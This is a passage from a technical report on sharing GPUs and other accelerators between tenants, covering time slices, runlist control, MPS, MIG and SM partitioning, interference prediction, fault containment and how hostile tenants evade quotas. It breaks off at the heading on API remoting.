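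Sources disagree about whether the GPU can stop a kernel in the middle of a thread block. Wang and colleagues write that NVIDIA GPUs switch compute work only between blocks, but they also list saving registers as a major source of switching overhead, and a finished block has no registers to save. Liu and colleagues write that the GPU also saves program counters, which implies that it can stop inside a block. This seems more likely. If the GPU had to wait for blocks to finish, a tenant could overrun its time slice by writing a block that loops forever.

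### Shares from slice lengths

If every context always has work, its share of the GPU depends on its slice and on the time lost to switching. Let s be a context's slice and c the time for a switch. The context's share is

s / (sum of all slices + number of contexts × c)

Suppose tenant A should get three times as much of a GPU as tenant B, and each switch takes 0.2 milliseconds. The operator could use long or short slices:

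| | A 6 ms, B 2 ms | A 0.6 ms, B 0.2 ms |
|---|---|---|
| A's share | 71% | 50% |
| B's share | 24% | 17% |
| Lost to switching | 5% | 33% |
| Longest wait for A | 2.4 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Longest wait for B | 6.4 ms | 1.0 ms |

Short slices reduce waiting but waste more of the chip's time on switching. With the A100's estimated 59 microseconds per switch, the loss in the right-hand column would be about 13%.

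Shen and colleagues measured such a loss on a GV100. When two busy processes shared the GPU under the ordinary round-robin scheduler, each ran at 45% of its solo speed, so the GPU lost about a tenth of its throughput. When XSched divided the time 75/25 by changing the processes' slices, they ran at 70% and 26% of their solo speeds. The loss was only 4%, probably because the GPU switched between them less often.

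The driver can also list a context more than once in each round. Suppose four contexts have 2-millisecond slices. If the runlist is A, B, C, D, a command from A may have to wait for three other slices. If the runlist is A, B, A, C, A, D, the command waits for at most one, and A's share of the time rises from a quarter to a half. According to Wang and colleagues, NVIDIA's embedded driver can give higher-priority groups both longer slices and more places on the list, although in their tests the driver treated all processes equally.

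Zheng and colleagues tried a much more unequal split on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. Their system, gpu_ext, lets an administrator load small policy programs into NVIDIA's open-source driver. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that checks a program for safety before running it inside the operating-system kernel. In one test, two urgent processes and four background processes shared the GPU. The policy gave the urgent processes 1-second time slices and the background processes 200-microsecond slices. The urgent processes' 99th-percentile launch latency was 95% lower than under the default scheduler, and the background processes lost no throughput.

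That result depends on the urgent processes being idle much of the time. If the two urgent processes always had work, each round would give them 2 seconds in total and the four background processes 0.8 milliseconds in total, or 0.04% of the GPU. One urgent process could also wait a full second for the other. Such slices suit urgent work that comes in short bursts, but a tenant with urgent status could take almost the whole chip by submitting work constantly.

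Slice lengths also can't cap a tenant's use when the other tenants are idle. The scheduler skips contexts without work, so a tenant with a 25% share then gets the whole GPU. To hold the tenant to 25%, the driver has to take its context off the scheduler's list for part of the time.

### Taking a context off the list

GCAPS, which Wang and colleagues built for Jetson boards, enforces priorities by replacing the GPU's runlist. They added about 300 lines to NVIDIA's embedded driver and made each program call the driver before and after every stretch of GPU work. At the first call, the driver compares the program's operating-system priority with that of the program using the GPU. If the calling program has the higher priority, the driver prepares a new runlist that contains only that program's groups, writes the list's address to the hardware and waits for the hardware to accept it. The driver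 records the displaced program's groups and restores them after the higher-priority program makes its second call. When no real-time program needs the GPU, the ordinary programs take turns using it.

This makes the worst case much easier to predict. Under round-robin scheduling, let G be the GPU time a program needs, L the slice length, c the time for a switch and n the number of other programs using the GPU. Wang and colleagues show that the others can delay the program by up to

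n × (L + c) × G / L

with G / L rounded up. If a program needs 10 milliseconds and shares the GPU with four others, 1-millisecond slices and 0.2-millisecond switches give a delay of up to 48 milliseconds. Under GCAPS, the highest-priority program waits only for changes to the runlist. Let e be the longest time for one change, including the switch, and k the number of stretches of GPU work. The program makes two changes for each stretch and may also have to wait for changes that other programs have already started, so the delay is at most

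(3k + 1) × e

Wang and colleagues measured a maximum of about 1 millisecond for e on both boards, so a program with one stretch of GPU work waits up to 4 milliseconds instead of 48.

They also ran seven programs together on the Xavier for 30 seconds, including a graphics program and one that used only the CPU. The highest-priority program needed about 10 milliseconds of GPU work. When programs slept while waiting for the GPU, the highest-priority program's slowest response fell from 45 milliseconds under the default scheduler to 10 under GCAPS, and its calculated worst case fell from 60 to 16. But GCAPS did worse than some alternatives in simulations where programs used the GPU only briefly, because changing the runlist took up too much of the time.

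GCAPS works only if programs cooperate. A real-time program that never makes its second call would keep every lower-priority program off the GPU.

Liu and colleagues built Ghost, also called GVM, into NVIDIA's open-source driver and tested it on A100 GPUs. It controls unmodified programs. For each process, the driver creates control files like those of cgroups, the Linux feature that limits the processor time and memory a group of processes can use. One file sets the process's slice and another freezes the process. To apply these settings, the driver sends requests to the GPU's firmware to change a group's slice, detach the group from the runlist or attach it again. Freezing a process for 700 milliseconds of every second would limit it to about 30% of the GPU, however long its kernels run and even if the rest of the chip is idle.

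Ghost can also hold back background work automatically while an urgent process is busy. It intercepts the urgent process's launch calls to count its launches, and inserts a marker about every 2 milliseconds to track how many kernels have finished. The kernels go directly to the hardware without waiting for a decision from Ghost. Liu and colleagues argue that this is more efficient than scheduling from outside the driver. In their test, XSched kept the GPU's compute units busy 86.0% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the GPU's own switching.

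Tests of Ghost used a chat model as the urgent process and an image generator in the background. When both fitted in a 40 GB A100's memory, ordinary time slicing raised the chat model's 99th-percentile time to first token to 10.4 times its normal level. On an 80 GB A100, again with enough memory for both, the chat model responded faster with Ghost than with any other system tested. The image generator ran at 88% of the speed it reached when NVIDIA's hardware partitioning gave it half the GPU.

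The comparison with XSched is less convincing. Liu and colleagues write that XSched preserved the chat model's latency on the 40 GB GPU but let the image generator run at only 23.4% of its full speed. They also write that XSched failed to keep the chat model's latency low on the 80 GB GPU. They don't explain why the problem differed between the two GPUs.

### How soon a running kernel stops

XSched stops a process by setting the slice of its time-slice group to zero, and resumes it by restoring the old value. This takes 90 lines of code and stops both the running kernel and everything in the process's hardware queues. But it can't stop one stream and leave another in the same process running.

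XSched can stop a single queue with a debugging interrupt, but this works only for idempotent kernels. Shen and colleagues found the interrupt by tracing CUDA's system calls to a request that writes to a control register on the GPU. This makes the GPU stall every running kernel and enter a handler routine. XSched extends that routine to abort the chosen kernel and let the others continue.

On the GV100, XSched's 99th-percentile delay was 32 microseconds and stayed about the same for kernels up to 2 milliseconds long. Shen and colleagues don't say which of the two methods they used in this test, so the result doesn't show that setting a slice to zero is that fast. But the A100 estimate makes that speed plausible, since saving a context without loading another would take about 30 microseconds.

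A preempting system can also hide part of the delay by starting the switch early. *GPREEMPT* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combines a yield mechanism based on time slices with hints that urgent work is coming. An urgent request usually needs its input data prepared before it can use the compute units, so GPreempt starts the switch during this preparation. Suppose a switch takes 80 microseconds and preparing the data takes 50. If both start together, the request waits only 30 microseconds after its data is ready. Fan and colleagues report preemption within 40 microseconds, including for kernels that can't safely restart.

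These delays are far shorter than the 1 millisecond that GCAPS can take, but the measurements aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues' figure for GCAPS includes the system call, the scheduling decision, the new runlist and the switch, all measured on small embedded boards. Overlapping the switch with other work lowers Fan and colleagues' figure.

Even a 1-millisecond delay in stopping a job is short enough for most quotas. If a background job runs 200-millisecond kernels and the driver takes 1 millisecond to stop it, the job exceeds its allowance by about 0.1% of a one-second window. With XSched's check at the start of each kernel, the excess could be 20% of the window. Time slices also let the driver enforce a device-hour budget against a kernel that never ends, if the GPU can stop partway through a block. They don't make a FLOP budget easier to enforce, because a slice limits only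 time.

### Who gives the order

A control that acts on the driver can still be easy to evade if the command to apply it comes from the tenant's own process, as it does with XSched's preloaded library.

For gpu_ext, Zheng and colleagues added about 100 lines to NVIDIA's driver so that a policy runs whenever a process creates a time-slice group. The policy can set the group's slice, its priority and how often it appears on the runlist, and gpu_ext writes these values into structures that the GPU's firmware reads. Because this happens in the driver, a tenant can't avoid the settings by bypassing the CUDA library. The policy can also block the group's creation, so an operator could write one that counts each tenant's groups and stops a tenant from gaining extra turns by starting more processes.

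Policies loaded in this way are easier to change than policies built into the driver. An administrator can replace a gpu_ext policy without restarting the applications, whereas Zheng and colleagues list GCAPS and GPreempt among the systems whose policies are fixed in modified drivers. In their tests, the hooks caused a slowdown of less than 0.2% when no policy was loaded. The policies can be fairly long, with 408 lines for one that adjusts slices and 925 for one that controls preemption. A mistake in either could still starve a tenant, even if eBPF's checks prevent it from crashing the machine.

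Ghost assumes that tenants may be hostile to each other but have no administrator rights. It trusts the host's operating-system kernel, the driver and the GPU's firmware. Fixed slices and freezes should hold under these assumptions because the driver applies them. The automatic policy is probably weaker because it relies on intercepted launches to tell whether an urgent process is busy. An urgent tenant could keep background tenants off the GPU by launching a stream of useless kernels, unless the operator also limits the urgent tenant's time. None of these systems can enforce limits on the machine's owner.

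### When memory delays the switch

Slice lengths have little effect when processes are waiting for memory. If programs together need more memory than the GPU has, the driver can keep some of their data in the host's memory and move pages of it to the GPU when a kernel needs them. Zheng and colleagues ran pairs of such programs on the RTX 5090 and found that changing their slice lengths improved performance by less than 1%. Policies for choosing which pages to move reduced the total completion time by 55% to 92%.

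Paging can also delay context switches. Liu and colleagues found that the GPU can't switch promptly while a process has unresolved page faults, which are requests for data not yet in GPU memory. A process that constantly causes page faults can therefore hold the GPU after its slice ends. Adding Ghost's scheduling to a version that already limited each process's memory cut the chat model's 99th-percentile time to first token by 95.5%. Faster paging then cut it by another 26% with the same time slices.

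The shortest measured delays therefore aren't guaranteed on a GPU whose tenants overfill its memory. An operator can avoid the problem by admitting only programs whose data fits, but that leaves memory unused when programs need less than they reserved. Ghost instead gives each process a memory limit. When a process exceeds its limit, Ghost moves that process's own pages to the host, so one tenant can't push out another's data. To track memory use, Ghost has to redirect ordinary memory allocations to the paging system, which Liu and colleagues say adds about 1% overhead.

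### The slice as a maximum

Operators who rely on time slices need to know how long they last, and researchers have often had to find this out themselves. Wang and colleagues found a default of 1,024 microseconds in the embedded driver, while slices lasted about 2 milliseconds on an A100 in the Berth experiments.

The length set in the driver is also only an upper limit. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, identified this limit by measuring how programs' timing changed when they shared a GPU. They then used it to estimate how long another program's slices lasted. The slices varied in length, which revealed the other program's overall pattern of GPU use.

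Slice lengths are a poor record of how much GPU time a tenant has used. Suppose a tenant's context has a 2-millisecond slice but runs out of work after 0.3 milliseconds in every round. If the operator deducts full slices from the tenant's compute budget, it deducts almost seven times as much GPU time as the tenant used. The operator needs to record when each context starts and stops running, or accept an estimate.

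An operator could also use measurements of this kind to check that a new slice setting has taken effect. A test program could time its own interruptions while another process keeps the GPU busy. If the operator halves the other process's slice, the longest interruptions should shrink by about the same amount. The test would therefore reveal a driver update that silently ignored the setting.

### What the vendor controls

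These systems set their policies in software, but they need hardware support to stop an arbitrary running kernel. Given the same priorities, XSched can stop a running kernel on the GV100 but has to wait for it to finish on the older K40m, which lacks a suitable interrupt. NVIDIA GPUs have had this kind of interrupt since the Pascal generation.

Vendors also control access to this feature. Shen and colleagues say their method for stopping running kernels on the GV100 uses an undocumented and potentially unstable driver interface. If NVIDIA removed that interface, XSched could go back to withholding commands or inserting checks, but urgent work would again have to wait for the current kernel. An operator could keep the old driver instead, but would miss later fixes and support for new chips.

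The open-source driver reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues could learn from its code which requests change time slices and detach groups, and add their own scheduler around these requests. But the requests are still carried out by closed, signed firmware, which an operator can neither inspect nor replace with a modified version. If a firmware update changed the meaning of a request, Ghost would have to change too.

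NVIDIA could solve much of this problem by documenting an interface for time slices and detachment on all its GPUs, as it has partly done for its automotive platform. Privileged software could then set limits without developers having to search the driver for usable requests, though the firmware would still have to apply those limits correctly.

### Accelerators without a usable switch

Moving these systems to other vendors' chips would take new work, even where the hardware has the necessary features. Shen and colleagues write that recent AMD, Intel and Arm GPUs can also interrupt running commands, but they used interrupts only on NVIDIA GPUs. Zheng and colleagues designed gpu_ext with AMD's queues in mind but left an AMD version to future work.

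Some chips can stop a queue but not the command already running. A firmware release in July 2024 gave Intel's NPU 3720 this ability, seven months after the chip went on sale. When XSched suspended a job with eight half-millisecond commands in flight, stopping the queue cut the wait for the job to stop from about 4 milliseconds to about half a millisecond. Stopping the queue added no measurable overhead, unlike the checks that XSched inserts into GPU kernels.

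On NVIDIA's DLA, XSched can only withhold commands that it hasn't yet launched. If a job has eight 200-millisecond commands in flight on such a chip, urgent work could wait 1.6 seconds for them all to finish. The wait could be 200 milliseconds on a chip that can stall its queue, and about a millisecond or less on a GPU whose driver can trigger a context switch.

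## Dividing one chip between tenants

A time slice gives one context the whole GPU, even if its kernels are too small to fill it. In *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, Bakita and Anderson ran an image-recognition network on a consumer GPU and found that it used only 40% of the SMs on average. An operator can use the idle SMs by running several tenants' kernels at the same time on different parts of the chip. A tenant with its own SMs also doesn't have to wait for another tenant's kernel to finish.

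### The Multi-Process Service

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from different processes run at the same time. Without MPS, each process has its own time-slice group, and the GPU runs one group at a time. MPS starts a server process and puts the channels of all its clients into the server's group. When that group's turn comes, the GPU takes commands from every client at once. Each client keeps its own page tables, so it can't read another client's memory. Each client also writes directly to its own queue, so launches take no longer than they would without MPS.

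Tenants can lose GPU time by joining MPS. Suppose three busy processes share a GPU in 2-millisecond slices, and two of them become MPS clients. Those two then share one slice, so together they get two of every four milliseconds instead of four of every six.

An operator can cap the fraction of the GPU that a client may occupy by setting an environment variable before the client's program starts. The cap stays the same for as long as the client's context exists. Bakita and Anderson's experiments suggest that the compute work distributor enforces it in the way an NVIDIA patent describes. NVIDIA GPUs group their SMs in pairs, and each client has a number of credits. A client loses a credit when one of its thread blocks goes to a pair it isn't already using, and gets the credit back when its last block leaves that pair. If it has no credits left, its new blocks can go only to pairs where it already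 has work.

The hardware therefore limits how many pairs a client occupies but doesn't reserve any particular pairs for it. Bakita and Anderson demonstrated the problem by running three clients, each capped at half the GPU. The first spread a light workload across half of the pairs, and the second filled the other half. When the third arrived, the hardware placed its blocks on the first client's pairs because they had more room. The second client then finished, but the other two had used all their credits and couldn't move to the free pairs. Half of the GPU sat idle while two tenants, each entitled to half, shared the rest. NVIDIA's documentation had recommended caps that add up to more than 100%, and Bakita and Anderson suggest that NVIDIA withdraw this advice.

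They tested driver version 550.78. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that MPS has also offered static partitions since release 610. Each SM in a static partition has only one owner, which should prevent this kind of crowding, but a client can't borrow idle SMs from another partition.

### Choosing particular SMs

A green context, a CUDA feature, reserves a set of SMs for one queue of work. The program that creates the queue chooses the set, so green contexts suit an operator whose own software launches every tenant's kernels. A tenant that launches its own kernels could presumably put them in an ordinary queue instead.

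The reserved set can also differ from the one requested. *The GPU Needs an Operating System*, by the research company OpenInfer, describes tests on an RTX PRO 6000, an NVIDIA GPU with 188 SMs. A request for 164 SMs produced a partition of 168 and left 20 for other work. A program can also specify a green context for a single kernel in a CUDA graph. When OpenInfer did this with a 32-SM context, CUDA accepted the setting, but the kernel ran on all 188 SMs.

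AMD's counterpart to the SM is the compute unit, and a compute-unit mask lists the units that a queue's kernels may use. OpenInfer restricted an urgent job on an MI300X to as few as 152 of the chip's 304 units, and the job slowed by at most 1.7%. When a background job used the other 152 units, the urgent job slowed by 9.5%, and the background job reached 52% of the chip's peak rate for matrix arithmetic.

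Masks are useful on this chip because priorities didn't interrupt running work. In the test described earlier, a command waited 180 milliseconds behind a lower-priority kernel that ran for 200 milliseconds. AMD's hardware can save a running kernel and restore it later, but a queue's priority doesn't trigger this. A mask that kept the long kernel off some units should have let the urgent command start there at once. The MI300X results come from one trial of each test with synthetic work, so they are only a rough guide.

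Bakita and Anderson built nvtaskset, a tool that lets an operator choose which SMs an unmodified CUDA program uses. It runs the program as an MPS client and loads a small library into the process before CUDA loads. Just before each launch, the library writes a mask into the kernel's description, and the GPU runs the kernel only on the pairs of SMs in that mask. The operator can change the mask from outside the program while it runs, and the change applies from the next kernel. When Bakita and Anderson repeated the three-client experiment with fixed halves, the third client finished a quarter of a second sooner.

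The nvtaskset paper describes this partitioning as hardware-enforced, and the GPU does keep a badly behaved kernel inside its mask. But code in the tenant's own process writes the mask, using a setting stored in memory that the process shares, so a hostile tenant could probably give itself a wider one. nvtaskset also supports only programs that use one GPU each. It can run at most 15 of them at a time, because a time-slice group holds at most 128 channels, and the MPS server and each program need eight apiece.

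### Separate instances

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides more of the chip. Each instance has its own SMs, its own scheduling hardware, and its own part of the memory and of the L2 cache, which all SMs otherwise share. The administrator chooses the instances and has to stop the work running on them before changing their sizes. MIG can limit a hostile tenant, because a tenant can't use SMs outside its instance, but it can't limit the machine's owner, who can change the division.

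MIG is available on only some high-end NVIDIA GPUs, and it wastes part of the chip. An A100 has 54 pairs of SMs in seven clusters, but MIG uses only seven pairs from each cluster, leaving five pairs, or 9% of the total, idle. MIG's most equal split between two tenants gives one tenant four clusters and the other three, or 52% and 39% of the chip's SMs. On an H100, 6% to 15% of the SMs stay idle, depending on instance sizes. Bakita and Anderson suspect that MIG leaves out these SMs so that instances of the same size are identical, because some clusters have more working SMs than others.

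| Method | What it divides | Who sets it, and when | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS cap | Number of SM pairs a client occupies | Operator, before the program starts | Hardware, but clients can share SMs |
| Green context | Set of SMs for one queue | Program, when it creates the queue | GPU, for work in that queue |
| Compute-unit mask | Set of AMD compute units for one queue | Program that owns the queue | GPU, for work in that queue |
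| nvtaskset | Set of SM pairs for each kernel | Operator, at any time | GPU, using a mask written in the tenant's process |
| MIG | SMs, L2 cache and memory | Administrator, after stopping the work | Hardware |

Bakita and Anderson compared three of these methods on an A100. They ran a large matrix multiplication on 57% of the GPU and interfering work on the other 43%. When the interfering work used memory heavily, MIG did best, followed by nvtaskset, and the MPS cap was only slightly better than no partitioning. When the interfering work was mostly arithmetic, nvtaskset beat MIG because MIG left some SMs unused.

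### What the tenants still share

Except under MIG, tenants with separate SMs still compete for the L2 cache and for memory bandwidth. A few SMs can use most of that bandwidth. On the RTX PRO 6000, OpenInfer measured how fast different numbers of SMs could read memory:

| SMs in use | Share of the chip's SMs | Share of the measured peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 16 | 9% | 72% |
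| 24 | 13% | 99% |

A tenant with an eighth of the SMs could therefore leave very little bandwidth for anyone else. A tenant can also lose many SMs and hardly slow down. When OpenInfer took a quarter of the SMs away from a language model that spent much of its time waiting for memory, the model slowed by only 3.3%.

How much a tenant slows down depends on both workloads. In *Mosaic*, Strati, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran one kernel beside various others on an RTX 3090, each on its own SMs. Interference increased its running time by between 2% and 115%. On an H100, they ran each of two kernels beside the same memory-heavy program. The two made similar use of the cache and memory bandwidth, but one took 1.3 times as long as it did alone and the other took twice as long. The kernel that slowed less had more other work to do while it waited for data.

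Total bandwidth also predicts interference poorly. When Strati and colleagues switched the memory-heavy program from reading to writing, it moved more data but slowed its neighbour less. A limit on each tenant's gigabytes per second would not account for this difference.

Tenants also share the chip's power supply. If they draw too much power together, the GPU lowers its clock speed, which slows even tenants who stayed within their shares. Strati and colleagues saw this fairly rarely, though how often it happened varied between systems.

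A share of SMs therefore doesn't guarantee a tenant's speed, but it does limit how much arithmetic the tenant can do. On a chip with 188 SMs and a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, a tenant confined to 24 SMs can perform at most about 1.1 × 10^19 operations in a day, however little its neighbours use. As with whole devices, an operator can count this maximum against the tenant's compute budget without knowing what the tenant's kernels did.

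### How much idle capacity can be recovered

OpenInfer's main experiment tested how much background work a GPU could do without seriously delaying urgent work. The urgent work imitated one GPU's part in serving Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters. A green context reserved most of the RTX PRO 6000's SMs for the urgent work, and background work ran on the rest. OpenInfer allowed each model step to take up to 6% longer than the 99th-percentile step time without background work.

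The table gives the background work's speed as a fraction of the best speed the same kind of work reached with the whole GPU.

| Background work | SMs it used | Fraction of a GPU recovered | Increase in the model's median step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16 | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| Synthetic | 32 | 0.15 | 4.7% |
| Synthetic | 48 | 0.23 | 5.1% |
| Matrix multiplication | 20 | 0.09 | 4.7% |
| Matrix multiplication | 32 | 0.13 | 9.9% |

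The synthetic work kept its data in the cache and produced nothing useful, so 0.23 is an upper limit for this method. The matrix multiplications came from NVIDIA's library and represent ordinary jobs better. Within the 6% allowance, they recovered less than a tenth of a GPU.

The difference comes mostly from the cache and memory. Giving away 32 SMs slowed the model by 2.3% even when those SMs sat idle. Running synthetic work on them added 2.4 percentage points to the slowdown, while running the matrix multiplications added 7.6. Before any background work started, an MPS cap with about the same number of SMs slowed the model by 7.1%, more than a green context did, although OpenInfer ran this test only once.

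Even the synthetic result might not hold across a large system. When 64 GPUs serve one model together, each step has to wait for the slowest of them. With 48 SMs given away, OpenInfer estimates that this waiting would raise the slowdown to nearly 7%, just over the allowance.

OpenInfer builds systems for sharing GPUs, so it has an interest in showing that existing tools leave capacity unused. It reports that its research system recovered 0.22 of a GPU while slowing a language model by 0.3%. The system runs the whole model in a single kernel, which gives some of its SMs to background work and can pause that work. But this test used a much smaller model than the main experiment, and its background work, again synthetic, used almost no memory bandwidth, so it left out the interference that caused most of the trouble in the main experiment.

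Software can ration memory bandwidth if the background kernels limit their own traffic. When OpenInfer's kernels did this every few microseconds, they could read 280 to 365 GB a second while slowing the urgent work by 2% to 7%. When the host instead released the traffic in bursts lasting milliseconds, 400 GB a second slowed the urgent work by 38%. The finer control has to be in the kernel's code, so it depends on the tenant's cooperation, as an inserted stop check does.

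### Requests to chip makers

OpenInfer concludes that software alone can't remove these overheads, and it recommends that chip makers add several features. The first is a way to pause background work within 5 to 20 microseconds and resume it without starting over. NVIDIA's drivers can already trigger a context switch almost this quickly, but a switch stops everything in the context. The proposed feature would pause only the background work while urgent work continues.

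It also asks for cache and memory priorities that software can change while programs are running. MIG separates tenants' memory, but only between fixed instances. Another request is for the GPU to apply a partition set for a single kernel, which would have avoided the problem with CUDA graphs. OpenInfer's workaround added 1.4 milliseconds to each model step, which normally took about 39 milliseconds.

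The remaining requests are for priority between instructions on the same SM, faster signals and queues, detailed counters that ordinary programs can read, and limits on data copying and power. Without limits on copying, background transfers from the host slowed the urgent work by 21%.

These features would help most with priorities. Counters could also help an operator enforce a compute budget, but only if a tenant couldn't alter the readings before they reached the operator.

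### Predicting interference before a launch

An operator can also avoid interference by holding back a background kernel when it would slow urgent work too much. Mosaic, a system by Strati and colleagues, predicts how much two kernels will slow each other. It first measures each kernel running alone, including its memory traffic and how often it waits for data. It then works out where the two kernels' blocks will go, when they will overlap and what they will compete for. It uses formulas to estimate the effects of competition for arithmetic units, and a small machine-learning model to estimate those of competition for cache and memory.

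Mosaic was tested on four types of GPU with kernels absent from its training data. When the two kernels had separate SMs, its median error was 5% to 6%, but one prediction in twenty was wrong by more than about 25%. When the kernels could share SMs, the median error was 6% to 11%, and one prediction in twenty was wrong by more than about 40% to 50%. Two earlier predictors had median errors of 11% to 38% with separate SMs and 78% to 424% with shared ones.

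A scheduler built on Mosaic uses these predictions to decide whether to launch each background kernel. It launches the kernel only if

time used so far + time for kernels in flight + predicted time for overlapping kernels + time for the remaining kernels ≤ p × time alone

The times on the left are for the urgent request, and p is the slowdown the operator allows. Suppose a request takes 12 milliseconds alone and p is 1.25, so it has to finish within 15 milliseconds. It has used 6 milliseconds, its kernels in flight need 1 more, and the kernels after the overlap need 4. If the overlapping kernels would take 3 milliseconds beside the background kernel, the total is 14 and the scheduler launches the background kernel. If they would take 4.5, the total is 15.5 and the background kernel has to wait.

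Strati and colleagues tested the scheduler with five AI models on an H100, using one for urgent requests and another for background work. They set p to 1.1, 1.25 and 1.6. With the scheduler, at most 1.2% of requests exceeded the allowed slowdown. With green contexts alone and p at 1.1, 2% to 54% did, even though the urgent model had most of the SMs. The urgent model's 99th-percentile latency under green contexts was 1.1 to 7 times its normal level.

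Keeping delays this short could leave little time for background work. With p at 1.1, a Llama language model in the background ran at about 2% of its solo speed on average, compared with 56% with p at 1.6. The scheduler can partition the SMs or let both jobs use all of them, and with p at 1.1 it never partitioned them. Launching background kernels at the right moments worked better than giving them a permanent share.

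The scheduler uses an interception layer to catch kernel launches, so it works only if tenants cooperate. It also needs measurements of their kernels, and the operator has to retrain Mosaic for each type of GPU. A hostile tenant could write a kernel that used little memory while the operator was measuring it and much more afterwards. Even with honest tenants, Mosaic doesn't account for drops in clock speed when the chip reaches its power limit.

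### A hostile neighbour on the same SM

Two MPS clients can have blocks on the same SM, where they share a load/store unit that handles almost every memory instruction. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, found that one client can keep this unit so busy that the other's instructions hardly ever get through. When they ran an attacking process with only 32 threads on each SM beside kernels from NVIDIA's libraries, a matrix multiplication took up to 1,221 times as long as normal on an A100 and up to 563 times as long on an H100.

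The attacker doesn't need administrator rights, but its threads have to run on the same SM as the victim's, and in the same one of that SM's four sections. They also have to start before the victim's and always have another memory instruction ready. The attack fails if the victim's block uses all of a resource such as the registers, or if the victim uses memory very little. A test kernel with no memory reads took at most 1.4 times as long. The older V100 was much less vulnerable, with a maximum slowdown of about 14 times.

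An MPS cap offers little protection because the attack needs so little of the GPU. When Han and Talbot limited the attack to 32 threads on a single SM, the victim's kernel could still take 750 times as long as normal on the A100 and 563 times as long on the H100. A kernel finishes only when its last block does, so delaying one block delays the whole kernel. The attacker could stay well within its quota while the victim used up its device-hour budget waiting.

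Han and Talbot infer from MIG's design, without reporting a test, that MIG stops the attack by giving each tenant its own SMs. Static MPS partitions should stop it for the same reason, if the attacker can't leave its partition. To stop the attack while letting tenants share SMs, an operator would need a change in the chip. Han and Talbot suggest that the hardware give fair turns to waiting memory instructions from different tenants.

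### When one tenant's program fails

MPS clients also share a context, so a fatal error in one client's kernel can end every client's work. Liu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of memory fault and five SM faults, such as an attempt to run an invalid instruction. Programs could trigger nine of the memory faults. Seven of those nine, and all five SM faults, stopped every client.

They found a way to contain the memory faults by changing about 1,000 lines of NVIDIA's open-source driver. The GPU's report of a memory fault includes the number of the channel that caused it, so the driver can identify the client. Normally, the driver passes a fatal fault on to the firmware, which shuts down the whole time-slice group. The modified driver deals with it first:

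1. It stops the GPU from taking new commands from the shared group and asks for a context switch.
2. It redirects the bad memory access to a dummy page, so that the blocked instruction can finish.
3. Once the group is off the GPU, it ends the faulty client and lets the others resume.

In tests, this contained all seven faults that would otherwise have spread. A language model running beside a faulty client did not visibly slow down. Ending the faulty clients took up to about a second when as many as eight failed together.

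This method doesn't work for SM faults, because the GPU doesn't report which client caused them and closed firmware handles the rest. Liu and colleagues instead keep a standby copy of each program outside MPS. The standby shares the original's data in GPU memory, so it doesn't have to reload it. After an SM fault, a language-model service returned to normal speed within 355 milliseconds, whereas the outage lasted 5.5 seconds when the standby had to reload the model. Each standby uses about 600 MB of GPU memory.

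Liu and colleagues cite a study of over 2.1 million GPU-hours on H100s in which 94% of reported faults were memory faults. This suggests their driver change would contain most accidents. But a hostile tenant can choose which fault to cause, and would choose an invalid instruction. The standby limits the damage because the recovered programs run in separate contexts, taking turns on the GPU, until the operator removes the faulty program. If that program fails again, it stops only itself.

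Static MPS partitions partly protect against SM faults without a standby. Each SM has one owner, so the driver can trace an error to the right partition. But the operator can no longer lend a tenant's idle SMs to its neighbours, which was the main attraction of MPS.

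## Tenants who write their own kernels

Cloud customers usually bring their own programs, including the kernels that run on the accelerator. Most of the interception layers described so far work only if those programs leave the operator's libraries in place. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious tenant could bypass XSched, or submit so many commands that other tenants hardly get to use the accelerator. They suggest removing tenants' direct access to the accelerator and running XSched in a trusted server that submits work for them.

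A tenant without administrator rights can get around a limit in five main ways. The table shows how each affects an operator who relies only on an interception layer and can't interrupt a running kernel.

| Weakness | Quota | Priority | Device-hour budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls avoid the layer | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Kernel runs for a long time | Holds on average, if the layer deducts overruns | Fails | Holds, with a small overrun |
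| Kernel never ends | Fails | Fails | Fails until someone ends the process |
| Kernel has no working stop check | Holds on average, if the kernel ends | Fails if the kernel is long | Holds, if the kernel ends |
| Tenant starts extra processes | Fails if the layer counts by process | Urgent work waits longer | Fails if the layer counts by process |

### Calls that avoid the interception layer

A preloaded library runs inside the tenant's process with the tenant's own permissions, so the tenant can bypass it. The library then can't delay or count the tenant's commands, so none of its limits work. Limits set elsewhere still apply, so the cluster scheduler can record device-hours and end the job, and the driver can enforce its time slices.

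*MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of bypass on network cards. The cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets machines exchange data without involving the operating system in each transfer. A program gets a queue from the operating-system kernel, then writes work to it and rings a doorbell itself, much as it would with a GPU. Each queue uses some of the card's small on-chip memory, so a tenant who creates too many can push out other tenants' entries. In one test, a tenant with 100 queues cut another's throughput from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits a second.

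MTRDMA's library checks each request for a new queue against the tenant's quota. The check worked as intended on programs that used the library. A program with a quota of 100 asked for 200 queues and got 100.

Wang and colleagues then tested programs that avoided the library, each asking for 100 queues. A program that never loaded the library created all 100. After they added a sandbox that lets a process open the device only if it has the library, that program created none. Another program loaded the library, so the sandbox let it open the device, but it called the original functions underneath and created all 100 queues, while the library recorded none. A cap in the operating-system kernel of 20 objects per tenant reduced this to 9, because the card's driver uses about 11 objects for each program.

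This cap is hard to bypass, but it counts queues, registered memory regions and other objects together. One tested database program needs only two queues but 1,000 memory regions. Under a cap of 20 objects, it could register just 13 small regions. A cap of 1,000 would accommodate it but would also let a hostile tenant create 100 queues. MTRDMA therefore uses the library for precise quotas and the cap as a backstop. It also compares the library's records with the operating-system kernel's, and corrected false records within 1.06 seconds in all 45 trials.

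An operator could combine a library and a cap in the same way on an accelerator, with the cap limiting the number of contexts or queues. But a tenant can monopolise a GPU with a single queue if its kernels run long enough, so the operator would also have to control when the tenant submits work or how long that work runs.

### API remoting
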